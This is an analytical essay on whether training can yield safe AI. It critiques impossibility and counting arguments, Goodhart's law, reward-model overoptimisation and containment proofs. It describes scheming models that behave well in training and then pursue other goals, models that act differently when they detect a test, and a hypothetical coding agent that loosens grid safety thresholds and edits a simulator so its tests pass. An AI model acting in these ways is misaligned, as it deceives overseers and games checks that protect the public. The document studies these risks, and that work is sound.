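Developers can decide what kind of system to build, but they rely on training to select one behaviour from all those the network could produce. Premise 4 of the freedom argument is that training always leaves some harmful freedoms unconstrained. One reason to think so is that a large network can represent so many behaviours, and so few of them are safe, that training seems to have almost no chance of finding a safe one.

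Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, gives an unusually explicit version of this argument. It starts from a paradox about machine learning and adds several theorems, two of which concern how rare safe systems are. (Another, on how hard it is to check a system, is about verification.)

### The enumeration paradox

People use machine learning for tasks whose rules they can't write out in full, since otherwise they would write an ordinary program. A safe system has to follow rules such as "avoid harm" in countless contexts, and a model learns such a rule from examples that mark out its boundaries. Yao argues that to produce a complete set of examples, someone would need to know how the rule applies in every context, which is what people couldn't write out. Yao calls this the enumeration paradox and concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

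The argument is weakest where it moves from examples to the list. Yao supports the claim that people can't write out the rules by citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi, known for observing that we know more than we can tell. But Polanyi's observation also explains how people can supply examples without having the rules. Most of us can find a friend in a crowd, even though we can't describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it. Similarly, people label messages for a spam filter without having a full definition of spam.

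The examples also don't have to be complete. Learned spam filters work on new messages, though they make mistakes, and they couldn't work if a model could learn a rule only from examples that covered every context. Yao's conclusion is only about perfect safety, and the paradox is somewhat persuasive there, because labelled examples cover only the kinds of situation that somebody thought to label.

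### Counting the safe functions

Yao's scarcity theorem quantifies how rare safe behaviour is. Suppose a system answers yes or no to every possible input. Its function is the complete list of its answers. If the inputs are strings of m bits, there are 2^m inputs and therefore 2^(2^m) possible functions. Yao assumes that exactly one of them is perfectly safe, so the safe share is 2^(−2^m). For m = 10, that is about 1 in 10^308.

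Yao counts functions as if m were the number of bits in each input, but defines a system's expressiveness m as its ability to fit any yes-or-no function on m inputs. There are only 2^m such functions, so for m = 10 the safe share would be 1 in 1,024. Yao could fix this by letting m stand for bits throughout, but the assumption that only one function is safe is a bigger problem.

An assistant might receive requests coded as 10-bit strings, which allow 1,024 possible requests, and either carry out or refuse each one. Four of the requests are dangerous, such as one to open a valve on a chemical tank. The assistant is safe if it refuses those four, whatever it does with the other 1,020. Of all the possible functions from requests to responses, one in 2^4, or 16, is safe. Yao's assumption allows only one safe function. If that function refuses everything, an assistant that carried out even a harmless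 request, such as reporting the weather, would count as unsafe.

In general, if k inputs are dangerous and each has one safe answer out of two, the share of functions that are safe is 2^(−k), however many inputs there are in total. Safe functions are still rare in realistic cases. The share is about one in a million with 20 dangerous requests and about 1 in 10^154 with 512. A language model can receive far more than 512 dangerous requests, so Yao is probably right that nearly all the functions such a model could represent are unsafe.

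But useful functions are just as rare. If the assistant ought to carry out 512 of the requests, only 1 function in 10^154 carries out all of them. Developers do train networks to translate French and recognise cats, which would be impossible if training couldn't find very rare functions. The rarity of safe functions alone is therefore no reason to think that training can't find them.

Yao also argues that no feasible network could store all the rules of safety, because laws and taboos are arbitrary and hard to compress. Yao does not estimate how much space the rules would need or how much is available. A hundred million words of statutes and regulations would take up less than a gigabyte as plain text, whereas the weights of a large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Applying the rules to a new case is much harder than storing them, but the difficulty is a matter of skill rather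 than storage space.

### A target with no volume

The second rarity theorem is geometric and treats each setting of a network's n weights as a point in n-dimensional space. A set of points has measure zero if it takes up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a square. A point chosen at random has zero probability of falling in such a set. Yao's theorem states that the robustly safe settings have measure zero for ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit passes on a positive signal unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

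The proof gives a network with weights w a safety margin M(w), which is the distance from the inputs it may receive to the nearest point where its output turns unsafe. The network is robustly safe if M(w) is at least some threshold ε. Yao notes that M changes continuously with the weights and assumes that its gradient is not zero, so some small change in the weights reduces the margin. Yao infers from this that every safe setting has unsafe settings arbitrarily close to it, so the safe settings can't fill any volume.

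But continuity implies the opposite. If the margin is above the threshold, a small enough change in the weights leaves it above the threshold. Suppose a network has one weight w and sets a robot's speed to w times x metres per second, where x is a reading between 0 and 1, and speeds above 2 are dangerous. The output turns unsafe at x = 2/w, so the margin is 2/w − 1. This is at least 1 for every weight between 0 and 1, so if the weight can be anything from 0 to 10, a tenth of the possible settings are robustly safe. At w = 0.5 the margin is 3, and raising the weight to 0.51 reduces it only to about 2.9.

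The same holds with a trillion weights. If at least one setting has a margin above the threshold, so do all sufficiently similar settings, and together they have positive volume, though it may be a tiny share of the whole. The safe settings would have measure zero if safety required an exact value, such as a speed of precisely 1.37 metres per second, but most safety requirements set limits, which allow a range of values.

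Yao's own simulation doesn't fit the theorem either. Of 50,000 linear policies with random weights, 186 (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 0.01, whereas a set of measure zero would be expected to yield none. Someone who could recognise a safe policy would find one in about 270 random draws, on average, without any training.

Yao claims that the safe set has measure zero both for perfect safety and for every error tolerance above zero, so the claim also covers the simulation, which allowed a small hazard. The proof for tolerances above zero treats the policies that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one. It should be the other way round, since every driver who stays under 30 miles an hour also stays under 50.

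A further theorem, the "topological alignment trap", states that a training run will almost surely never meet the safe set. This requires more than the safe set having measure zero, since a fly crossing a room may easily hit a hanging sheet of paper, even though the sheet takes up almost none of the room's volume. Yao therefore assumes as an axiom that the safe set is thinner, more like a thread than a sheet. The theorem then follows for a path unrelated to the safe set, but the objective steers the path that training takes. A steered path can reach a very small target, as when a marble released in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point, although that point has no volume.

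### Universal approximators

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without assuming that only one function is safe. A universal approximator is a network design that, given enough units, can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, and most common designs are of this kind. Yao argues that nearly all the functions they can approximate are full of "catastrophes", points where a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output, and that any useful network must therefore be full of them too.

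Yao bases the claim about functions on a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney, reading it to mean that singularities are dense in almost every smooth function, but Whitney's result is closer to the reverse. A typical smooth map from one plane to another has only two kinds of singularity, folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, and most of the plane has neither. The next step also fails, because a network design that can imitate any function can imitate a constant as well as a violently unstable function. We can't infer what a particular trained network represents from what its design could represent.

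A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. In networks of these units, Yao counts a catastrophe wherever a unit switches between these two behaviours. The slope of the unit's output changes at that point, but the output doesn't jump. Moving the input by 0.01 near the switch changes the output by at most 0.01.

The formulas also give impossible results. One of them implies that the largest safe network, for two-dimensional inputs and a tolerance δ of 0.001, has a complexity of about 0.00003. Complexity here means something like the number of units, so even a network with one unit would be too complex to be safe. But a single unit has one straight boundary, and in a disc of radius 1, at most 0.13 percent of the area lies within 0.001 of that boundary. Yao's formula implies that practically the whole disc is catastrophic. It also implies that the catastrophic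 share grows as δ shrinks, even though fewer points lie within a shorter distance of a boundary. An earlier formula in the same paper implies that the share falls.

Yao makes a separate argument based on the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a network's outputs are to changes in its weights. In trained networks, the outputs are millions of times more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. Yao infers that small changes in the input must have drastic effects. But the matrix describes sensitivity to changes in weights, and a deployed network usually keeps its weights fixed while its inputs vary.

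The paper has a stronger case with adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered almost imperceptibly so that a network gets them wrong. Researchers have found them in many kinds of network, and they are good evidence that learned systems can be brittle. Yao takes them to show that real tasks are themselves unstable. But when a tiny alteration makes a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, the correct answer is still "panda", so the instability in that case is in the network rather than the task.

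Yao raises the objection that neural networks are very useful in practice, and replies in part that training is biased towards stable regions. Yao correctly adds that this bias guarantees nothing about inputs unlike the training data. But if training is biased, we can't judge how likely it is to produce an unstable function from the number of such functions alone.

### Evidence that fits endless functions

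In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) makes a related argument that doesn't depend on geometry. Arvan compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence from before that moment fits both. That date has passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one. Arvan concludes that no test can show which function a model has learned until it is too late, and that studying the model's internal workings can't either, because that evidence is also finite.

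This is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Those observations fit equally well with emeralds being "grue", which in a simplified version of Goodman's definition means green until some future date and blue afterwards. Yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. Philosophers still disagree about what justifies expecting them to stay green, but they don't conclude that we know nothing about emeralds.

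If Arvan's argument showed that we can't rely on a language model, it would also show that we can't rely on anything else we know from experience. The evidence that a bridge has stood for a century, or that a babysitter has been kind for twenty years, is consistent with the bridge collapsing or the kindness ending next week. Arvan recommends keeping AI systems in line as we do people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But our evidence that those practices work is also finite, and it is consistent with the hypothesis that they will stop working tomorrow.

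Arvan could reply that people and models differ. We know a good deal about human motives, partly from our own case, and babysitters have been in charge of children before. No AI system has had power over humanity, so any prediction of what one would do with it goes far beyond the evidence. Unlike an emerald, a model may also recognise a test and have a reason to behave well during it. Arvan makes these points himself, and they are more worrying than the puzzle about induction. But they depend on facts about particular models, such as whether they recognise tests and what they do when they believe nobody is watching. Experiments can provide evidence about those facts, although the puzzle was supposed to show that they couldn't.

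Arvan also notes that infinitely many aligned goals and infinitely many misaligned ones fit the same test results. If both groups are infinite, we can't tell by counting which is more likely. We need to weight the possibilities, and in machine learning that weighting comes from the training process.

### Training does not pick at random

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against this kind of reasoning. It responds to an argument, set out in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. According to this argument, a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward in training, while a schemer could have almost any goal and would earn a high reward as part of its plan. There are therefore "more" possible schemers,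 so other things equal we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network that has learned a general pattern must give specific answers to new questions, while one that has overfitted, meaning it has only memorised its training data, can give any answers. There are therefore vastly more overfitted functions than general ones, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce overfitting.

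They illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems, which have 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 training problems right has more than 430 million digits. The share of those functions that also get at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. The network still learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

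Many statisticians once expected the counting argument to hold. A polynomial with as many adjustable coefficients as data points can pass through every point and still swing wildly between them, an example Belrose and Pope cite from a standard 2006 textbook. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so they have more than enough degrees of freedom, in the statistical sense, to memorise everything. Yet wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, if developers adjust the starting weights and learning rate to the width.

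Bad solutions do exist, and some are close to good ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on questions outside their training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53 percent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Some had weights close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5 percent. Ordinary training did not find these bad solutions, even though its objective did not penalize them.

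Part of the explanation is that training selects weights, and some functions correspond to far more settings of the weights than others. Suppose, as a toy model, that a network's weights hold 1,000 bits. A general rule uses 100 bits and the other 900 can take any value, so 2^900 settings implement it. Memorising the training answers uses 600 bits, so 2^400 settings do that. Each of those 2^400 settings might produce a different function, so there could be 2^400 memorising functions and only one general rule. But if we chose at random among all the settings that fit the data, the odds in favour of the rule would be 2^500 to 1. Adding another 1,000 bits would not change these odds, which suggests why extra weights need not cause overfitting.

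Real training doesn't choose weights at random either, since each adjustment is meant to reduce the error. Belrose and Pope note that networks are also biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. Researchers don't yet have a complete theory of these biases, but they see their effects whenever a network answers a new question correctly.

Belrose and Pope think the deeper mistake is using the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability unless we have a reason not to. The answer it gives depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In a well-known example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less is 1/2 if every length is equally likely, 1/4 if every face area is, and 1/8 if every volume is. We need to know how the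 factory works to tell which is right. Similarly, the share of "safe" AI systems depends on whether we count functions, settings of the weights or goals.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument that safe behaviour is too rare to find with the creationist claim that evolution could never have found a working protein, since the odds of assembling one at random may be as low as 1 in 10^77. But selection preserves useful mutations, and working proteins tend to resemble other working proteins. The proteins behind our perception of red and green, for example, are about 96 percent alike. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise search outwards from existing systems and human data instead of drawing from all possible minds. The comparison explains well why the number of possibilities alone is no obstacle. It is less reassuring about safety, because a search finds what its selection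 pressure favours, and we still have to ask whether training favours the behaviour developers want.

### Counting goals

Defenders of counting arguments reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things, which is a good answer to the parallel with overfitting. The alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth have both argued for a corrected version, and other defenders weight each possibility by its simplicity. As the toy model shows, a count weighted this way predicts that networks will generalise, so the failure of one way of counting doesn't refute all the others.

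The next step in the corrected argument concerns goals. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that "the goal is", with the rest left to chance, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". If simpler specifications are more likely, a random goal may be more likely than the intended one. Training wouldn't correct this in a system that understood its situation, because the system could give the right answers whatever its goal was. Developers can detect overfitting by testing the network on new questions, but a competent schemer would answer those correctly too.

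A preference for simplicity can also work against scheming. A deceptive system must track both the truth and the story it is telling, which takes more computation than honesty. This extra computation may matter a great deal if training favours quick computation, but hardly at all if training favours short descriptions. The same commenter would accept that counting gives negligible evidence if there were other reasons to rule out scheming by a system aware of its situation.

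Belrose and Pope reject the idea that a goal is a separate part of a network that could hold any content. They think a network learns many habits of behaviour, and that its "goal" is just our summary of them. They imagine a hospital program that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that searching through more plans wouldn't lead the program to blackmail the hospital's managers. It would more likely find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as one in which staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. This is a plausible argument against one kind of scheming, but such a plan would still harm patients who need surgery.

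Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their case against the counting argument can't support such a low figure, since refuting an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. The figure has to rest on their claims about the biases of training, which they outline only briefly. In a more cautious version of the counting argument, Carlsmith reasons that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. That seems a fair reason to investigate, but it is a poor basis for estimating how likely scheming is, because the estimate depends on biases in training that the argument leaves out.

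So the rarity of safe behaviour doesn't establish premise 4. Whether training finds safe behaviour depends on which of the behaviours that fit the training data a given method tends to produce, and people have to find that out by experiment. In one such experiment, a study of goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. It had learned a simple rule that fitted its training, but not the rule its developers intended.

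Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. One would not expect this from the counting argument, because a vast number of bizarre rules also fit the new examples and fail elsewhere. But the researchers knew which two rules they needed to tell apart. Developers of a general-purpose model don't have a list of all the rules that its training data fail to distinguish, and some of those rules may differ only in situations too dangerous to stage.

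## What optimisation does to outcomes the objective leaves out

In the coin experiment, the agent learned a different rule from the one its developers intended. A different problem arises when a system learns exactly what its developers reward. They train it on a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want that covers only some of the things they value. A system that pursues the proxy hard enough may use up the things it leaves out. This is a second reason to believe premise 4, that training always leaves some harmful freedoms unconstrained, and a better one than the rarity of safe behaviour.

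The problem is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a hospital that earns a bonus for short waiting lists can shorten them by treating patients sooner, but also by making it harder to join.

### Twelve units and three goods

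Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this idea into a theorem about a person and a robot. The person wants more of each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives the robot a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then keeps changing the world to bring the proxy as close as it can to its highest possible value.

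Suppose there are three goods and 12 units to divide among them. The person's utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only the first two goods. The person starts with 2 units of each of these and 8 of the third, and the robot moves units from the third to the first two.

| Units of each good | Proxy | Utility |
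|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

At first the robot helps, and the person is best off at the even split. But the proxy can still go up, so the robot continues until none of the third good is left.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still trade a little of it for more of an attribute in the proxy. But the final state isn't necessarily worse than the initial one. If the person had started with all 12 units in the third good, utility would have risen from 3.5 to 4.9.

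### When the loss has no floor

Square roots limit the damage, because a person left with none of a good loses only the utility it provided. With logarithms instead, the even split gives a utility of 4.2, but utility falls without limit as the third good runs out. When the third good shrinks from 0.1 units to 0.001, the proxy rises by less than 0.02 and the person's utility falls by about 4.6. Square roots might suit a good that people can do without, such as restaurant meals, while logarithms are closer to how people value a necessity such as breathable air.

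The second theorem's general condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states of the world at least as good as u is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds and some attribute outside the proxy can fall low enough, fully optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy takes utility to u or below, whichever algorithm the robot uses. If the condition fails, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed harm.

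Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

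### A new ability and an old objective

The theorem assumes that the robot can affect every attribute. The result supports the freedom argument because, in practice, a system's abilities determine which attributes it can affect.

A system might control the heating and lights in an office building, with an objective that rewards a comfortable temperature and low energy use. Leaving fresh air out of the objective does no harm as long as the ventilation fans have their own controls. Once the owner connects the fans to the system, it can also save energy by slowing them down. When it does, the people in the building start getting headaches.

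In the example with 12 units, this is like locking the third good at 4 units. The robot can only divide the other 8, so it gives 4 to each of the first two goods, and the person gets the best possible result. If someone removes the lock, the robot lowers the person's result from 6.0 to 4.9 while following the same objective. An objective that works for a system with few abilities can therefore become harmful when the system gains another, so developers have to check again what the objective leaves out.

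Greater skill in pursuing an objective can worsen outcomes that the objective leaves out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent therefore loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would probably never write a change that the operators accepted.

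### Experiments with reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured Goodhart's law in GPT-3-generation language models. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

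Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) in place of human judges, because having people judge enough answers would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and served as proxies. The researchers then optimised answers against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They checked the resulting answers with the gold model.

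The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, as in the table above. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gold score R was close to

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Under the first formula, the score peaks halfway to the distance at which the whole gain is gone. Under the second, it peaks about 37 percent of the way there.

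Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even where it no longer helps. This differs slightly from using up a resource, because the proxy is wrong about rare cases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers. Two are common and have true quality scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears only 2 percent of the time and has a true score of 0.4, but it has a spurious feature that the reward model scores highly. The reward tracks quality well in ordinary use, but strong optimisation picks the third answer.

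Larger reward models and more data reduced overoptimisation, and a larger language model did not make it worse. Gold scores for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the initial model, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence against a simple link between capability and overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They also warn that their formulas may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

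Later researchers found similar patterns with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits methods that have no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions, using an inexpensive language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model also graded a set of test answers. For the largest medical model, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 percent over steps 400 to 600, while the weaker grader's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The score still fell 16.4 points when Yang and colleagues randomly left out about half the criteria at each step.

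Sometimes optimising a proxy reward doesn't improve the true reward even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) rewarded a legal-reasoning model for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

These experiments show that overoptimisation is common, but the losses are modest compared with the unlimited loss in the theorem. That isn't very reassuring, because the tests measured the quality of written answers, and a bad answer on a benchmark can't do much damage. Whether newer models game their tasks more often as they improve is a separate question.

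### The case for a limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They start by observing that training never fully achieves its objective. A network of finite size can't represent the ideal function exactly, the training data are only a sample, and training stops before it finds the best weights. The objective also differs from what developers want, because nobody can write human preferences as a formula.

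Let M be a model's score on the training objective, G how well it meets the developers' real goal, and ξ = M − G the error. When training selects for very high M, the effect on G depends largely on the tails of G and ξ, meaning how often each takes extreme values. If G has the heavier tail, more optimisation keeps helping. As the tail of ξ gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

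Suppose an employer hires whoever gets the highest score on an exam. If luck affects the scores only slightly, the top scorer is probably able. If a few candidates have stolen the answers, the top scorers are mostly thieves. But if thieves are no less able than anyone else, the employer still does no worse on average than by hiring at random. Selection does worse than random only if the errors are large where the true value is low. This happened with the 12 units, because the robot raised the proxy by taking away the third good.

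Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves unconstrained. That is possible, but we can't infer how heavy the tails are from the number of directions. Maier and colleagues add that nobody can calculate the breaking point in advance, because this would require a formula for G. They therefore recommend stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

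If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can show that a proposed limit lies below it. A lower limit is safer than a higher one, but the argument doesn't establish how low the limit must be. The argument's two halves are also in some tension. If training never fully achieves its objective, real systems never reach the extreme that the worst results describe, although more computing power may bring them closer.

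### Replies and their costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that the proxy is incomplete, that it stays fixed, that the robot can reduce whatever the proxy omits to gain more of what it includes, and that the robot optimises as far as possible. People who think the problem is manageable reject one or more of these assumptions.

**Updating the objective.** People can change the proxy as they notice harm instead of leaving it fixed. In the example, the person should start with a proxy for the first two goods, where an extra unit adds most, and switch the robot off at the even split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updates improve utility if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. If the robot can be wasteful, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. Updating also requires that the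 robot not interfere with the changes.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested a version of this reply on small language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They collected new preferences on the latest answers, retrained the reward model and repeated the process four times. Overoptimisation decreased, but for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little remained after four. Updating works best when people can see the harm and undo it. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers can usually fix a particular failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

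**Penalties for side effects.** A robot that has to leave everything outside the proxy as it found it can't reduce the third good, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But a robot that starts from 2, 2 and 8 can't improve anything, so the person stays at 5.7 and never reaches 6.0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining this restriction with regular updates can reach the best state, though both are hard to put into practice.

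Things that nobody has listed are especially hard to protect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) protect them in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* by rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible. An agent can't put flowers in a vase it has broken, so the reward gives it a reason to walk around the vase. But in a simulated sushi restaurant, the reward also gave an agent a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by counting only the tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing.

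The exact method avoided both problems in the small grid worlds where it could run, but ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, where an approximate version reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to about 1. The method may also discourage good changes. If every possible state counts equally as a future goal, the agent loses some reward for eradicating a disease, because it can no longer reach the states in which people have the disease.

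The theorem doesn't apply if optimisation stops at the even split. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however little information people give about their preferences, there is some proxy that, if optimised to some limited extent, gives better results than an agent that knows nothing. The law doesn't specify how much optimisation that is.

Yang and colleagues could see the peak during training because they had a better judge, which cost about 20 times as much per word as the one they trained against. Developers may have no better judge for a system that does work people can't evaluate. A common alternative to stopping early is to penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Stopping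 early and adding a penalty both give up some of the performance developers wanted from training.

One reply to the theorem is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may already represent much of what people value but a short objective leaves out. A model could have learned that grid operators don't want it to loosen safety thresholds, even if nobody specified this. If so, the effective objective is less incomplete than the theorem assumes.

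Marklund and colleagues doubt that such generalisation is enough. They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe for a very capable agent. In their simplest case, the bound is about 9 billion bits, roughly a gigabyte, if one outcome in a million is safe, any given outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, and the agent has to reach a safe one at least half the time. They suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a realistic coding agent, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one.

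The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues consider grouping similar outcomes and conclude that it would hardly help, but they assume that a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome within it. That seems wrong for an energy grid, since many agents could prevent blackouts for a year but none could produce one exact sequence of sensor readings over that time.

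A more serious difficulty is that a model may know what people value without acting on it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training rewarded a model for whatever satisfied its judge. The answers got worse, even though both the model and the judge were language models that had learned from human writing.

A proxy that includes nearly every good also limits the damage in some cases but not in others. Suppose there are 100 goods and 400 units to divide among them, and the proxy omits one good. If utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, full optimisation lowers it only from 200 to 199. If utility is the sum of their logarithms, the loss is still unlimited. A model that has learned nearly all human values could therefore remain dangerous if the one it lacks is essential. It could learn about familiar needs such as clean air from human writing, but that writing may contain little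 about needs that nothing has ever threatened.

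## Whether the safety of a learned system can be proved or predicted

Training might still produce a safe system, through a good objective or good luck. The developers would need to know it was safe before relying on it. The third reason to believe premise 4 is that they couldn't know, because nobody can prove that an advanced system is safe or predict what it will do. Several theorems seem to support this, and many of them build on a result about computer programs that Alan Turing published in 1936.

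### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose there were such an algorithm, D. We could then write a program G that reads another program's text and uses D to check whether that program would halt if it read its own text. G runs forever if D answers yes and halts if D answers no. Now let G read its own text. It does the opposite of whatever D predicts, so D is wrong about G. Therefore no algorithm solves every case of this problem, and computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

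Questions about harm can be undecidable for the same reason, as a kind of proof called a reduction shows. For any program T that cannot affect the outside world, we can write a new program that runs T and then opens the valve on a chemical tank. The new program opens the valve if and only if T halts. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program will ever open the valve would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

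Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any such property that some programs have and others don't. Suppose a program q has the property and a program that never produces output lacks it. For any T, we can write a program that runs T and then behaves exactly like q. This program has the property exactly when T halts. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.) The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, which anyone can check.

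Both theorems are worst-case results, so they do not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, any programmer can prove that a loop that counts to ten will halt.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to AI that far surpasses human intelligence. It defines containment as a strategy that stops a program whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise lets it run. Such a strategy has to decide which programs are harmful, and the paper proves that this is undecidable using the reduction above, with a routine that harms humans in place of the valve. It then assumes that a superintelligence can run any program and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and concludes that no algorithm can contain it.

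An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but none of those programs can send spam without a network connection. The proof also depends on a demanding definition of containment, which requires the controller to allow every harmless program. A controller that may stop some harmless programs can stop every program it can't show to be harmless. In a 2016 version of the paper, Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would mean giving up the enormous benefits of superintelligence. That is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't depend on the halting problem.

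The 2016 version also discusses "busy beavers", simple machines that write the most symbols before halting of any machine with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers in general. At the time, nobody had proved whether about 40 of the five-state machines run forever. In 2024 an online group that included many amateurs settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. So people can solve particular cases of a problem that is undecidable in general. But difficulty can rise steeply with size. The five-state busy beaver halts after about 47 million steps, whereas one six-state machine runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before halting.

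*On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier paper by Yampolskiy, acknowledges that the containment proof holds only for arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, points out that the argument does not rule out work on the safety of future AI systems.

### Five kinds of impossibility

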